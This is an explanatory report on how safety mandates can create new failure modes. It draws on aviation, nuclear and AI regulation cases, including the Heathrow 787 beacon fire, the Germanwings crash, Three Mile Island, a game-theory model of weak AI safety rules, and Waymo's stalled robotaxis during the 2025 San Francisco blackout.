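# Safety rules that create new ways for AI systems to fail

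## What does it mean for a safety rule to create a failure?

Safety rules for automated systems usually add something to the system, such as a part, a data link, a stop control or a person who must approve a decision. Regulators have written such rules for aircraft, medical devices, self-driving cars and financial markets, and lawmakers have begun to write them for advanced AI. Sometimes the addition itself causes harm because it breaks or acts at the wrong moment. A *safety mandate* is a binding requirement from a law, a regulator or an official order whose stated aim is to reduce harm. A *failure mode* is a specific way a system can stop working or do harm. This report covers safety mandates that create new failure modes.

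A 2013 fire at London's Heathrow Airport is a good first example. It did not involve AI, but investigators reconstructed both the fire and the approvals that preceded it, so we can distinguish what the rules required from what the companies chose.

### A fire in a rescue beacon

On the morning of 12 July 2013, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 787 landed at Heathrow. Staff towed it to a stand, switched off its external power and left it empty. Eight hours later, someone in the control tower saw smoke. Firefighters found signs of fire in a gap between two overhead luggage bins and tried a handheld extinguisher, which had no effect. They pulled down ceiling panels and put the fire out with water about 25 minutes after boarding. Nobody was hurt, but the fire had damaged about 9.5 square metres of the rear fuselage roof.

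Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) traced the fire to the aircraft's emergency locator transmitter (ELT) in its *Report on the serious incident to Boeing B787-8, ET-AOP* (2015). An ELT is a radio beacon that helps rescuers find a crashed aircraft. An acceleration sensor switches it on at impact, or the crew can switch it on by hand, and satellites pick up one of its signals. It has to work even after the aircraft's other systems have failed. In a first bulletin six days after the fire, the AAIB (2013) noted that regulation required the beacon to run independently of the aircraft's electrical system, which is why it had its own battery. Honeywell, which designed the beacon, powered it with five lithium-manganese dioxide cells.

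The investigators considered the following sequence most likely. The battery's two wires were crossed and pinched under the cover of the battery compartment, either in the factory or later. This caused a short circuit that began to drain the battery. One cell ran flat before the others, which kept forcing current through it, and it went into thermal runaway, a rise in temperature that feeds itself. A device meant to limit the current did not protect the battery as its designers intended. With no barriers between the cells, the heat spread to the rest. The pinched wires had also kept the cover from sealing properly, and flames escaped onto the carbon-fibre composite fuselage, whose resin kept burning slowly after the battery was spent. According to the cell maker's figures, a pack that burns completely releases about 2,600 kilojoules, roughly four times the energy it can deliver as electricity.

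A *coupling* is a link through which trouble in one part of a system quickly affects another. Giving the beacon its own battery removed one coupling, the beacon's dependence on aircraft power. But it added another, because heat could spread from cell to cell in the battery and then from the beacon to the fuselage.

Nobody had planned for that second link. In the safety assessment for the 787's navigation radios, Honeywell listed three hazards for the beacon, all of them lost or wrong signals, and rated each as minor. Its engineers considered only whether a short circuit in the battery would cut the beacon's power. Boeing also asked Honeywell to check the beacon against conditions that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had drafted for the 787's much larger lithium-ion batteries, one of which concerned heat damage to the aircraft's structure. Honeywell replied that a separator inside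 each cell would keep temperatures safe and that the battery sat in a sealed compartment, and Boeing accepted this answer.

About 3,650 identical batteries were in service, and by August 2014 inspections and returns had turned up 35 beacons with trapped wires, ten of them with a bare positive conductor. The fleet was therefore exposed to a *common-cause failure*, in which many units fail together because they share a component, threshold, command or supplier. The Heathrow fire was not itself a common-cause failure, since only one beacon burned. Honeywell had found another beacon with the same fault in February 2013, which had drained harmlessly. It changed its assembly instructions that April but did not recommend checking the units it had already delivered.

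### Who required the beacon

American law did not require the beacon. Congress first mandated these beacons in 1970, after accidents in which searchers struggled or failed to find the aircraft, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation A-07-51* (2007). The mandate covered most general aviation aeroplanes, broadly the ones that airlines do not fly. The current regulation, *§ 91.207 Emergency locator transmitters* in the eCFR, the online federal code, still exempts scheduled airline flights and large-payload aircraft in air transport. Two weeks after the fire, the FAA gave 787 operators ten days to remove or inspect the Honeywell beacon. Its directive, *Airworthiness Directives; the Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013), acknowledged that the United States did not require a fixed beacon but that other countries might.

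Many countries required large aeroplanes to carry an automatic emergency beacon. Member states of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, carry its standards into national law. *Emergency Beacons (ELT)*, from Luxembourg's aviation authority (DAC), restates the relevant standard. An aeroplane needs at least two beacons, one of them automatic, if it may carry more than 19 passengers and its individual certificate of airworthiness dates from after 1 July 2008. Ethiopia issued the certificate for the Heathrow aircraft on 20 November 2012. If Part 7 of the Ethiopian Civil Aviation Authority's regulations, which covers equipment, followed the ICAO standard at the time, as is likely, Ethiopian law required an automatic beacon on that aircraft.

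The legal differences had practical effects within a week. On 18 July the AAIB recommended that the FAA have the Honeywell beacon disabled on all 787s. A Bloomberg story, preserved in a forum post by Pittsextra (2013) in *Ethiopean 787 fire at Heathrow*, reported that the British carrier Thomson removed the beacon within hours. All Nippon Airways, then the largest 787 operator, left it in because Japanese law required it on board. If the story is right, the Japanese mandate kept in place for a few days a part that investigators wanted switched off.

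### Three complaints about a rule

Someone who criticises a safety rule may mean that it failed to prevent harm, that it opened a new route to harm, or that it did more harm than good. People often move from one of these claims to another, although each needs its own evidence.

The most familiar complaint about safety rules is that they fail to prevent harm. *Effectiveness of Emergency Locator Transmitters (ELT)* (2024), by the United Arab Emirates' Air Accident Investigation Sector, reviewed crashes in the country between 2010 and 2023. Beacons frequently failed to activate, so the national rescue centre did not get the signals it needed, though this did not make the searches much longer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) discusses a similar case in AI, the Uber test vehicle that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber's managers could review how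 attentive their safety drivers had been, but rarely did. Both safeguards fell short, but neither injured anyone, because the danger came from elsewhere.

The Heathrow fire is different because the safeguard itself was the source of the danger. Without the beacon in its roof, the parked aircraft would have had nothing in that area that could start a fire. What follows is mainly about new routes to harm of this sort.

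The failures a safety rule creates need not involve anything breaking. A *false activation* is a safeguard acting when there is no danger, and most distress beacon activations are false. Cospas-Sarsat, the intergovernmental programme that relays beacon signals by satellite, put false alerts at 96.6% in 2024, or one real event for every 29 activations, in a status paper for an ICAO meeting (Cospas-Sarsat (2026)). A newer mandate may be adding to the number of false alerts. Under the standard in ICAO's *Guidance on Amendment 48 to Annex 6, Part I*, large aircraft with a first certificate from 2024 onwards must automatically transmit information that fixes their position at least once a minute when in distress. One way to comply is a beacon that can start transmitting while the aircraft is still flying. In the United States' *Effort to Reduce ELT(DT) False Notifications* (2026), American officials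 report that their mission control centre received 6,054 notifications from beacons of this type from January 2025 to June 2026. Someone in the cockpit had set off 70% of the ones it passed on to Mexico by hand, and a large proportion began at airport gates. The monthly average for Mexico rose from about 5 in early 2025 to 34 in the latest four months. The officials argue, plausibly, that false alerts interfere with the response to real emergencies, though they cite no rescue that went wrong because of one.

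A fire and a stream of false alarms fall far short of showing that the beacon mandate does more harm than good. Cospas-Sarsat data assisted in the rescue of 3,211 people in 2024 alone. That figure overstates the mandate's benefit, because it includes ships and hikers (aviation accounted for 17% of events), rescuers would have found some of those people anyway, and many of the beacons were probably bought voluntarily. It was also lucky that the aircraft at Heathrow was empty, because large airliners do not usually carry fire detection or suppression above the cabin ceiling, and the AAIB thought the same fire in flight could pose a significant safety concern. But the AAIB knew of no other significant thermal event in some 6,000 units of that design. On this evidence, the mandate created a real failure mode but was still very probably worth having. Judging whether safety mandates in general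 prevent more harm than they cause would take a wider count of both.

### How closely a failure traces to a rule

Saying that a rule "caused" the Heathrow fire leaves out several decisions that companies made. An *attribution grade* records how much of a failure is due to the rule. The grade is *required* if the rule specified the mechanism that failed, *compliance design* if the company chose that mechanism to meet the rule, and *voluntary* if no rule called for it.

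| Grade | Would the mechanism exist without the rule? | Could the company have complied another way? | Example from the beacon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required | No | No | A power source separate from the aircraft's |
| Compliance design | No, or not in that form | Yes | Cells with no barriers between them; wires that the cover could pinch |
| Voluntary | Yes | There was no rule to comply with | The same beacon on a domestic US airline flight |

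One device can therefore earn all three grades, depending on which part of it is being graded and where the aircraft is flying. Compliance design fits the fire itself best. A beacon that drew its power from the aircraft would have broken the rule, so the roof had to hold some stored energy, but the wires did not have to run where the cover pinched them. In 2014 Honeywell began routing them underneath the battery, where the cover could no longer catch them, and the beacon still met the same requirement.

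The first question is hard to answer because a mandate in one country can put a part on aircraft in another. The FAA's order covered six US-registered 787s, although American law did not require their beacons. Boeing was presumably building one aircraft for a world market in which many customers did need them. The Ethiopian aircraft might therefore have carried a beacon even without an Ethiopian rule. The answer to the second question can change when a rule is revised, because a mechanism that one version requires can become a company's choice under the next. The present British rule, the UK CAA's *CAT.IDE.A.280 Emergency locator transmitter (ELT)*, lets an airliner of the 787's age carry one beacon plus another approved means of locating it, instead of two beacons.

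It is unclear how far the rules determined the beacon's location. Where American rules require a fixed beacon, it must be as far aft as practicable and placed to minimise damage to it in a crash. Boeing put the 787's beacon in the rear fuselage roof. Airliners are exempt from the American requirement, so Boeing was not required to put it there, but a designer following the usual practice would have chosen somewhere similar, out of the cabin crew's reach.

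A grade of compliance design does not mean that the company broke a rule or cut corners. In 2005 the beacon's battery passed the tests required by the FAA's April 2000 standard. Laboratories mostly ran those tests on batteries in open air, outside the equipment they would power. In August 2006 the FAA tightened the standard to require that equipment contain the debris from a fire in a single cell. The beacon model that burned at Heathrow won its own approval in April 2007, but it used the battery that had already qualified under the old version, and the AAIB found that the FAA had no duty to go back and review that battery. The companies chose the design, and regulators approved it at each stage.

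### Four kinds of requirement

The beacon mandate added a physical part, but rules for automated systems more often add a link, a record, a control or a person. These four kinds of requirement are common, and each can make a system more fragile in its own way.

- *Connectivity* requirements oblige a machine to keep a communications link, so that its operators do not lose track of it or find themselves unable to reach it when something goes wrong.
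- *Logging* requirements oblige it to record what it does, so that a failure does not go unexplained, and then happen again, for want of evidence.
- A *kill switch* is a control that lets a person or authority stop a system from outside it, so that a system that is doing damage cannot simply carry on.
- A *human in the loop* is a person who must approve, monitor or be able to override an automated decision, so that a machine's mistake does not take effect before anyone has had a chance to catch it.

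## How can a safeguard make a system more fragile?

The four kinds of requirement add different things to a system, but the additions can weaken it in the same six ways. An added part can break. The system can come to depend on something it did not need before. Many units can fail together because they respond identically. A barrier or an access path can help the wrong person. A safeguard can send a surge of demand to a reserve that many units share. People or firms can behave differently because the safeguard exists.

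### Added parts and new dependencies

At the Enrico Fermi 1 nuclear reactor in Michigan, a part meant to limit the damage from a meltdown broke. The reactor's coolant, liquid sodium, entered at the bottom of the vessel, and metal panels directed it up through the core. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) reports that, late in the design, someone worried that molten fuel would run down those panels, collect at the bottom and restart the chain reaction. The designers added a cone-shaped guide to spread the fuel out and lined it with six pieces of zirconium, which has a higher melting point than the steel beneath.

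Two of the liners came loose, and the sodium carried them up towards the core. In June 1966 the sodium leaving one fuel element was 20 to 25% hotter than the sodium leaving the others, and by August the difference was 40 to 47%. Staff suspected faulty sensors and moved four fuel elements to check. On 5 October, with the reactor at about 15% power, radiation alarms went off. Two fuel elements had partly melted. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013) describes later calculations and experiments, which indicated that a liner had blocked about 97% of the coolant flow to them. The plant's engineers retrieved one loose liner, then found the other when they drained the vessel two years after the accident. *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (Costello, 1969) reported that the second liner was the more likely cause of the blockage because it was broad and flat.

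Further analysis convinced the owners that a total loss of coolant flow, which the liners guarded against, was impossible, so they did not replace the liners. They did add flow guards at the fuel inlets, which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) called an improvement in safety. Lochbaum thinks the design reviewers could have prevented the accident by asking what would happen if a liner broke loose. He does not mention a regulator ordering the liners, so Fermi 1 is evidence about safeguards and only indirectly about mandates.

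A safeguard can also make a working system stop whenever something else fails. Suppose a self-driving vehicle is fit to run 99.9% of the time, and a new rule forbids it to run without a communications link, which works 99.5% of the time. If the two fail independently, both work 0.999 × 0.995 ≈ 99.4% of the time. The vehicle is now unavailable about 0.6% of the time instead of 0.1%, or roughly 52 hours a year instead of nine.

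Most of that downtime comes from the link, so building a better vehicle would barely reduce it. Letting the vehicle carry on through short outages would help much more, if it can do so safely. The harm from an outage also depends on where the vehicle is at the time, since being stuck in the depot is a nuisance but stopping on a railway crossing is dangerous.

### When many units respond alike

If each of a thousand units has a 0.001 chance of failing on any given day, one unit a day fails on average, whether the units fail independently or all together. With independent failures, more than a few units rarely fail on the same day, but if the units fail together, all thousand fail on about one day in a thousand.

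| | Failures per day, on average | Days with no failures | Ten or more failures on one day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units fail independently | 1 | About 37% | About one day in ten million |
| Units all fail together | 1 | 99.9% | One day in 1,000, when all 1,000 fail |

This too is only an illustration, since real fleets fall somewhere between the two rows. But it shows why a regulator who looks only at average failure rates could miss the risk of a common-cause failure. Most of the time, the fleet whose units fail together would even look better. A safety mandate can push a fleet towards the second row by setting the same threshold or command for every unit, as German grid rules did when they required large numbers of solar installations to disconnect at the same frequency.

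### The captain outside the door

On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked the door behind him and set the autopilot to descend. The captain tried to force his way back in but could not, and the co-pilot flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

In response to the hijackings of 11 September 2001, international standards, and European law following them, required large passenger aircraft to have a cockpit door that resists intruders and that the pilots can lock from their seats. Cabin crew could enter an emergency code from outside if the pilots were incapacitated, but a pilot could refuse it with a switch. Without that switch, a hijacker could have got in by forcing a flight attendant to give up the code.

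The strength of the door and the pilots' lock have the attribution grade *required*. The way the code and the switch worked together is closer to *compliance design*, since manufacturers chose the details and regulators approved them. It is hard to see how a different lock would have solved the problem, because a hijacker could also try any method of entry that the captain could use against the co-pilot's wishes. The rule let whoever was inside the cockpit keep others out, on the assumption that the danger would come from the cabin.

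Within days of the crash, the European Union's aviation safety agency recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times. In 2016 it relaxed the recommendation and let airlines decide after assessing the risks. One crash does not show that the reinforced door was a mistake, because nobody can count the hijackings it deterred. But any control that overrides everyone else is dangerous if the wrong person holds it. A kill switch built for a public authority, for example, would also work for someone who stole the means to operate it.

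### Surges of demand on a shared reserve

Many safeguards rely on a reserve, such as spare staff, spare capacity or the attention of people in a control room. A reserve that is adequate for scattered problems may run out when a safeguard draws on it everywhere at once. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the sociologist Charles Perrow (1981), recounts how so many alarms sounded at the Pennsylvania nuclear plant in 1979 that the operators had to turn some off. The computer that printed out plant data fell an hour and a half behind. Perrow found a similar but slower problem at the national regulator, which had no reasonable system for analysing the significant events, about 2,000 a year, that the law required utilities to report. A fleet of self-driving vehicles can put similar pressure on its remote staff if many vehicles request help at the same moment and have to queue.

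False activations use up the reserve too. Suppose a detector shuts a machine down by mistake once in 1,000 days, and the danger it watches for arises once in 10,000 days. Even if the detector never misses, there will be about ten false stops for each real one. A company with a thousand such machines would have, on average, one false stop a day and one real stop every ten days. Because most stops are false, the staff who respond to them will soon expect the next one to be false too.

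A detector that makes ten false stops for every real one is still worth having if a real stop prevents more than ten times the harm that a false stop causes, leaving aside the cost of the equipment. Distress beacons have a worse ratio and are still very probably worth having. The detector is harder to justify when a false stop is itself dangerous, or when staff who have dealt with nine false alarms respond slowly to the tenth alarm.

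### People who behave differently because of a safeguard

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure for three reasons. An extra guard might be working for the attackers. Guards might do less because they expect colleagues to step in, which he called social shirking. And managers who feel better protected might take more risks, or overcompensate. The first problem is a form of common-cause failure. Sagan observes, in a passage quoted on the website Farnam Street, that components designed to be independent are not always so in practice.

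Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, accepted the warning but showed how much it depended on Sagan's numbers. In Sagan's example of shirking, one guard alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If each guard has a separate chance of stopping the attack, the force is most effective with two guards, at 84%, and useless with six. In the same example, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) instead assumes that each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The force then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly from there. With a multiplier of 0.95, the peak rises to nearly 100%.

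Bunn thought the multiplied version more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not find that the guards become useless. He also said that guards who feel hopelessly outnumbered may run away, so adding colleagues can make each guard more effective. With a larger force, a site can also require two people to carry out any critical task together, which protects against a traitor.

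In his reply, Bunn discusses an actual mandate, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's order for stronger security at commercial plants after the attacks. Interviews with guards and other sources gave him some evidence that certain plants had complied by lengthening hours, rushing hiring and training, and keeping pay tight. If so, the order increased the number of guards, but the way companies complied made each guard less reliable. Bunn proposed measuring the overall effect in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage.

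### Can an organisation manage the extra complexity?

Perrow doubted that better training or equipment could ever end accidents like the one at Three Mile Island. He argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems that have two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that the parts interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that the parts have so little slack between them that trouble spreads before anyone understands it. He called these accidents *normal accidents* because they come from the nature of the system, although they may be rare.

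During the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open, but the control-room indicator showed it as closed because it registered only the signal sent to the valve. Staff avoided one backup cooling system because they expected it to leak. After the accident, the reactor's manufacturer told operators to keep emergency cooling running at full strength in similar conditions. A few months later, this instruction proved dangerous at another plant, and the manufacturer largely returned to its earlier instruction.

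On Perrow's view, an added safeguard may deal with the failure its designers had in mind and still make an unforeseen one more likely, because it adds parts and interactions. The psychologist James Reason made a related point about operators. He thought that layers of engineered defences had largely protected many hazardous technologies against single failures, but had also made those technologies opaque to the people running them.

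Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers reached a more hopeful conclusion by studying what they called *high-reliability organisations*, which do dangerous work with few disasters. Their examples included air traffic control and two American aircraft carriers. They credited the good record to leaders who give safety the same priority as performance, staff who can act on their own judgement within a shared culture, constant learning from near misses, and a lot of redundancy. If they are right, adding a safeguard should usually help, provided the organisation trains for it and maintains it. Sagan would also require that the backups be truly independent and that people not become less careful because of them.

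I side mostly with a third group, engineers who think both schools missed something.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. The designers divided the sky into sectors with limited handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Its record is therefore weak evidence about systems that remain tightly coupled. They also object that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also make a system safer without making it more complex by replacing a hazardous material, removing a connection or simplifying a design.

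Neither Perrow nor the high-reliability researchers offer a way to calculate whether a particular safeguard will do more good than harm, but someone drafting a rule can at least check whether the safeguard adds or removes interactions. For the drafter, that check is more useful than asking whether accidents are inevitable. Removing connections also has a drawback. Perrow noted that loose coupling muffles warnings. After a similar incident in Ohio in 1977, an engineer at the manufacturer warned about the key mistake that operators later made at Three Mile Island, but the warning never reached the plant.

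Maas (2018) applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*. Many AI systems are opaque even to their developers, and some act faster than a person can intervene, so he expected them to be at least as prone to normal accidents as nuclear plants. He warned that self-monitoring software, automatic fail-safes and tripwires add interacting parts that can fail quietly or react unexpectedly. They can also encourage operators to trust the system too much. He made an exception for slower decisions, such as criminal sentencing, where a human in the loop may have time to catch an error. His argument is by analogy. It gives good reason to test AI safeguards for side effects but doesn't show how often they occur.

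More recent writers have borrowed from complexity theory, the study of systems whose overall behaviour is hard to infer from their parts. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that many applications now rely on the same few general-purpose models, so one defect can appear in all of them. They want regulators to act early and on a large scale, and to revise rules as evidence comes in. They also accept that automated oversight may become necessary where human checking cannot keep up. This is in some tension with their point about shared models, because an automated overseer used everywhere would be another shared component, and a defect in it could affect every system it checks.

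Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that companies may redesign or relabel products to escape a strict category, moving harm to places where regulators are not looking. He recommends simulating a rule before adopting it. His claim that this displacement is predictable goes further than his evidence, since he describes the pattern in general terms and does not measure it in any actual case.

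### A weak rule that makes firms do less

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari give a much more exact account of how firms might respond. Their model, in Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, has a regulator and two firms. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Events happen in this order:

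1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to some level of safety, or walks away.
4. The specialist raises the safety further, leaves it as it is, or walks away.
5. The firms share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the finished product. If either has walked away, both get nothing.

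In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer's level is *a* and the final level is *b*. With an equal split and the simplest cost figures, the developer's profit is *b*/2 − *a*², and the specialist's is *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)². Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last. These formulas give the following results for the paper's examples.

| Rule | Developer's level (*a*) | Final level (*b*) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
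| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the developer invests in safety because its work carries through to the final product and brings in revenue. A minimum safety level of 0.49 for the specialist alone weakens that incentive, because the developer can now do nothing and rely on the specialist, which still makes a tiny profit by complying. The product ends up slightly less safe than with no rule, and the specialist loses almost all its profit.

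The drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but with these figures, any minimum for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by up to a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one moderately above 0.5 raises safety. A "weak" rule in this model is therefore one set below the level the firms would have reached anyway. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split of the revenue that gives each firm a share, some rule of this kind backfires. They found the same effect in simulations where firms choose performance as well as safety.

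The last row of the table shows the opposite result. Both firms would earn more if they both invested more, but without a rule neither can count on the other to do so. If the developer went first and reached 0.5, the specialist would do best by stopping at 0.75, which would leave the developer worse off than before. Binding minimums for both firms prevent this, doubling safety and raising both profits by a third. If the minimums were set too high, though, one of the firms would withdraw.

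These results depend on customers paying for safety and on the regulator enforcing its minimums perfectly, and Laufer and colleagues do not test the results against the behaviour of real AI companies. Still, the model gives regulators a reason to check how safe downstream firms' products already are before setting a minimum for them, and to be cautious when a developer supports a rule that binds only its customers. In the example above, the weak rule raises the developer's profit by about 30%.

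## What happens when a machine is required to stay connected?

A driverless car needs a way to call for help, for example when it cannot interpret a road closure or a police officer wants it out of the way. California therefore requires a communications link, and companies employ *remote assistance* staff, who advise the car from a distance without continuously driving it. But a car that depends on the link can get stuck if the link fails or nobody answers. In San Francisco on 20 December 2025, according to the operator, the link worked but the staff could not keep up.

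### What California requires

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. Under the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company that wants to run cars without a driver must certify that each car has a link through which it can "seek and receive remote operations support, as applicable". The company must continuously monitor the car and the link, using a redundant network. It must also describe what the car can do if the link weakens or fails, but the rule does not prescribe what the car should do.

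California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, whose standards for remote staff also apply to commercial services, requires a company to explain how it assigns requests for help and decides how many people to have on duty. It sets no minimum number of staff and no limit on how long a car may wait for help.

Emergency services get firmer guarantees. From 1 July 2026, companies running highly automated vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) must certify the following:

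- Remote staff who know the vehicle's situation answer a dedicated emergency telephone line within 30 seconds.
- An official standing near the vehicle can reach such staff within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device.
- Remote staff can immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
- Within two minutes of an emergency geofencing message, which marks out a place on the map, the company will "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid an identified area".

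The geofencing duty changed during drafting. An earlier version, in California DMV's *Express Terms*, defined the marked area as one "where operation of autonomous vehicles is prohibited" until the public agency reopened it. Commenters objected that this went further than AB 1777, the 2024 state law behind the requirement, and the department changed the definition to match the law, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The final text therefore gives the company two minutes to issue its instruction but sets no deadline for the cars to leave the area.

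The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), is stricter than the regulation. It states that cars may not enter the area, any car already inside must leave, and violations may put the company's permit at risk. The difference would matter in a disaster, when a company could send its instruction on time to cars that cannot receive it or are boxed in by traffic.

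### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E started the blackout, which cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, gave the fullest account of its cars' behavior in a filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission. Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

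Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases a car would also send remote staff a request to confirm that it should proceed, and wait at the junction for a reply. Some lights went out at about noon, but this caused no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. By about 5 p.m. the cars were sending far more confirmation requests than usual. Replies slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions, adding to the congestion.

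At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about a car that was keeping a fire truck from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended service about nine minutes later and resumed it the next day in areas that had power. Lurie later said that the company had responded well once the city told it about the problems but needed to be more proactive, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

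Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, nearly two for each of the 829 vehicles. The count includes stops by cars that were merely stuck in traffic. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which confuses stops with vehicles. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove off by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. SFCTA reported at least 63 retrievals, while Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks made 62 and first responders made two.

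A Waymo representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA reported that at least three cars had hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

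Reaching the company was also hard. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that the city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The 30-second rule was not yet in force.

Most of the driving went well, however. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four successful crossings. Waymo did not separate unaided crossings from those that a person confirmed, so the figure does not show how well the cars would have managed alone. The cars were also not the only cause of the gridlock. Police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, and the city had advised residents to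 stay at home. Human drivers were stuck in the same jams, but they can usually move aside for an ambulance without asking anyone.

### Who chose the confirmation check

Waymo wrote that it had introduced the check, in which a car asks a person about a traffic light that looks dark, "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. This was sensible for a small fleet, because the light may only be hidden from the car's cameras, or an officer may be waving traffic through, and asking a person normally takes a few seconds. The check became a problem when hundreds of cars encountered dark lights on the same evening and had to ask the same pool of staff.

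The link has the attribution grade *required* because the rules then in force, which dated from 2018, called for a link to any remote operator, although Waymo would almost certainly have built one anyway. The confirmation check is *voluntary* because no Californian rule required a person to approve the crossing of a dark signal, and Waymo presented the check as its own precaution. There is an argument for *compliance design*, since driverless cars must obey traffic law and the check may have helped them do so, but treating the junction as a four-way stop already met that obligation.

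Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) two days after the blackout that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The later filing only partly supports that judgement. Waymo's managers did run short of staff, but its engineers had also programmed the cars to wait for an answer, however long it took.

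Waymo has since changed its software. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as having a blackout. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing in March that cars that meet dark lights in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also said that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it would not give numbers.

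Under the new design, one instruction changes how every car in a region behaves, so a badly drawn boundary could remove the human check from many junctions at once, including some where an officer is directing traffic. The instruction also has to travel over the link. The design is still probably an improvement, because it cuts the number of requests when staff are busiest.

### How a queue gets out of hand

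An example with invented numbers shows why the trouble arrived so abruptly. Suppose 20 operators each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they clear 40 a minute. If cars send 39 requests a minute, the operators are busy but keep up. If cars send 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after ten minutes 200 requests are waiting. A new request then waits five minutes before anyone looks at it.

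| Change to the example | Requests the staff can clear per minute | Waiting after ten minutes | Wait for a new request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| Five operators move to the emergency telephone line | 30 | 300 | 10 minutes |
| Five more operators join | 50 | 100 | 2 minutes |
| New software halves the requests to 30 a minute | 40 | 0 | None |

The queue also remains after the surge ends. If requests drop back to 30 a minute after the first ten minutes, the original 20 operators need another 20 minutes to clear the 200 waiting requests.

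The second row of the table suggests a possible side effect of California's new rule, which sets a 30-second limit for calls from emergency officials but none for requests from cars. A company short of trained staff could meet the limit by moving people from handling car requests to answering the telephones. More cars would then stall for longer, giving officials more reasons to call. Nobody has reported this happening, and a company can avoid it by training extra staff for the telephones.

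Real queues differ from the example in two ways. A car that is already waiting does not usually send a second request, so the queue cannot grow much beyond the size of the fleet. But stalled cars can trap other cars, which may then need help too. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the blackout. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that staff may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. He also suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would explain. SFCTA reported that Waymo had since created a triage system for operational problems.

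According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one assistant for about every 43 cars. That ratio can work on an ordinary day because the cars seldom need an answer from a person. If staffing was similar in December, each assistant would have had about 12 of the 829 cars in the affected area, even with all 70 serving only San Francisco.

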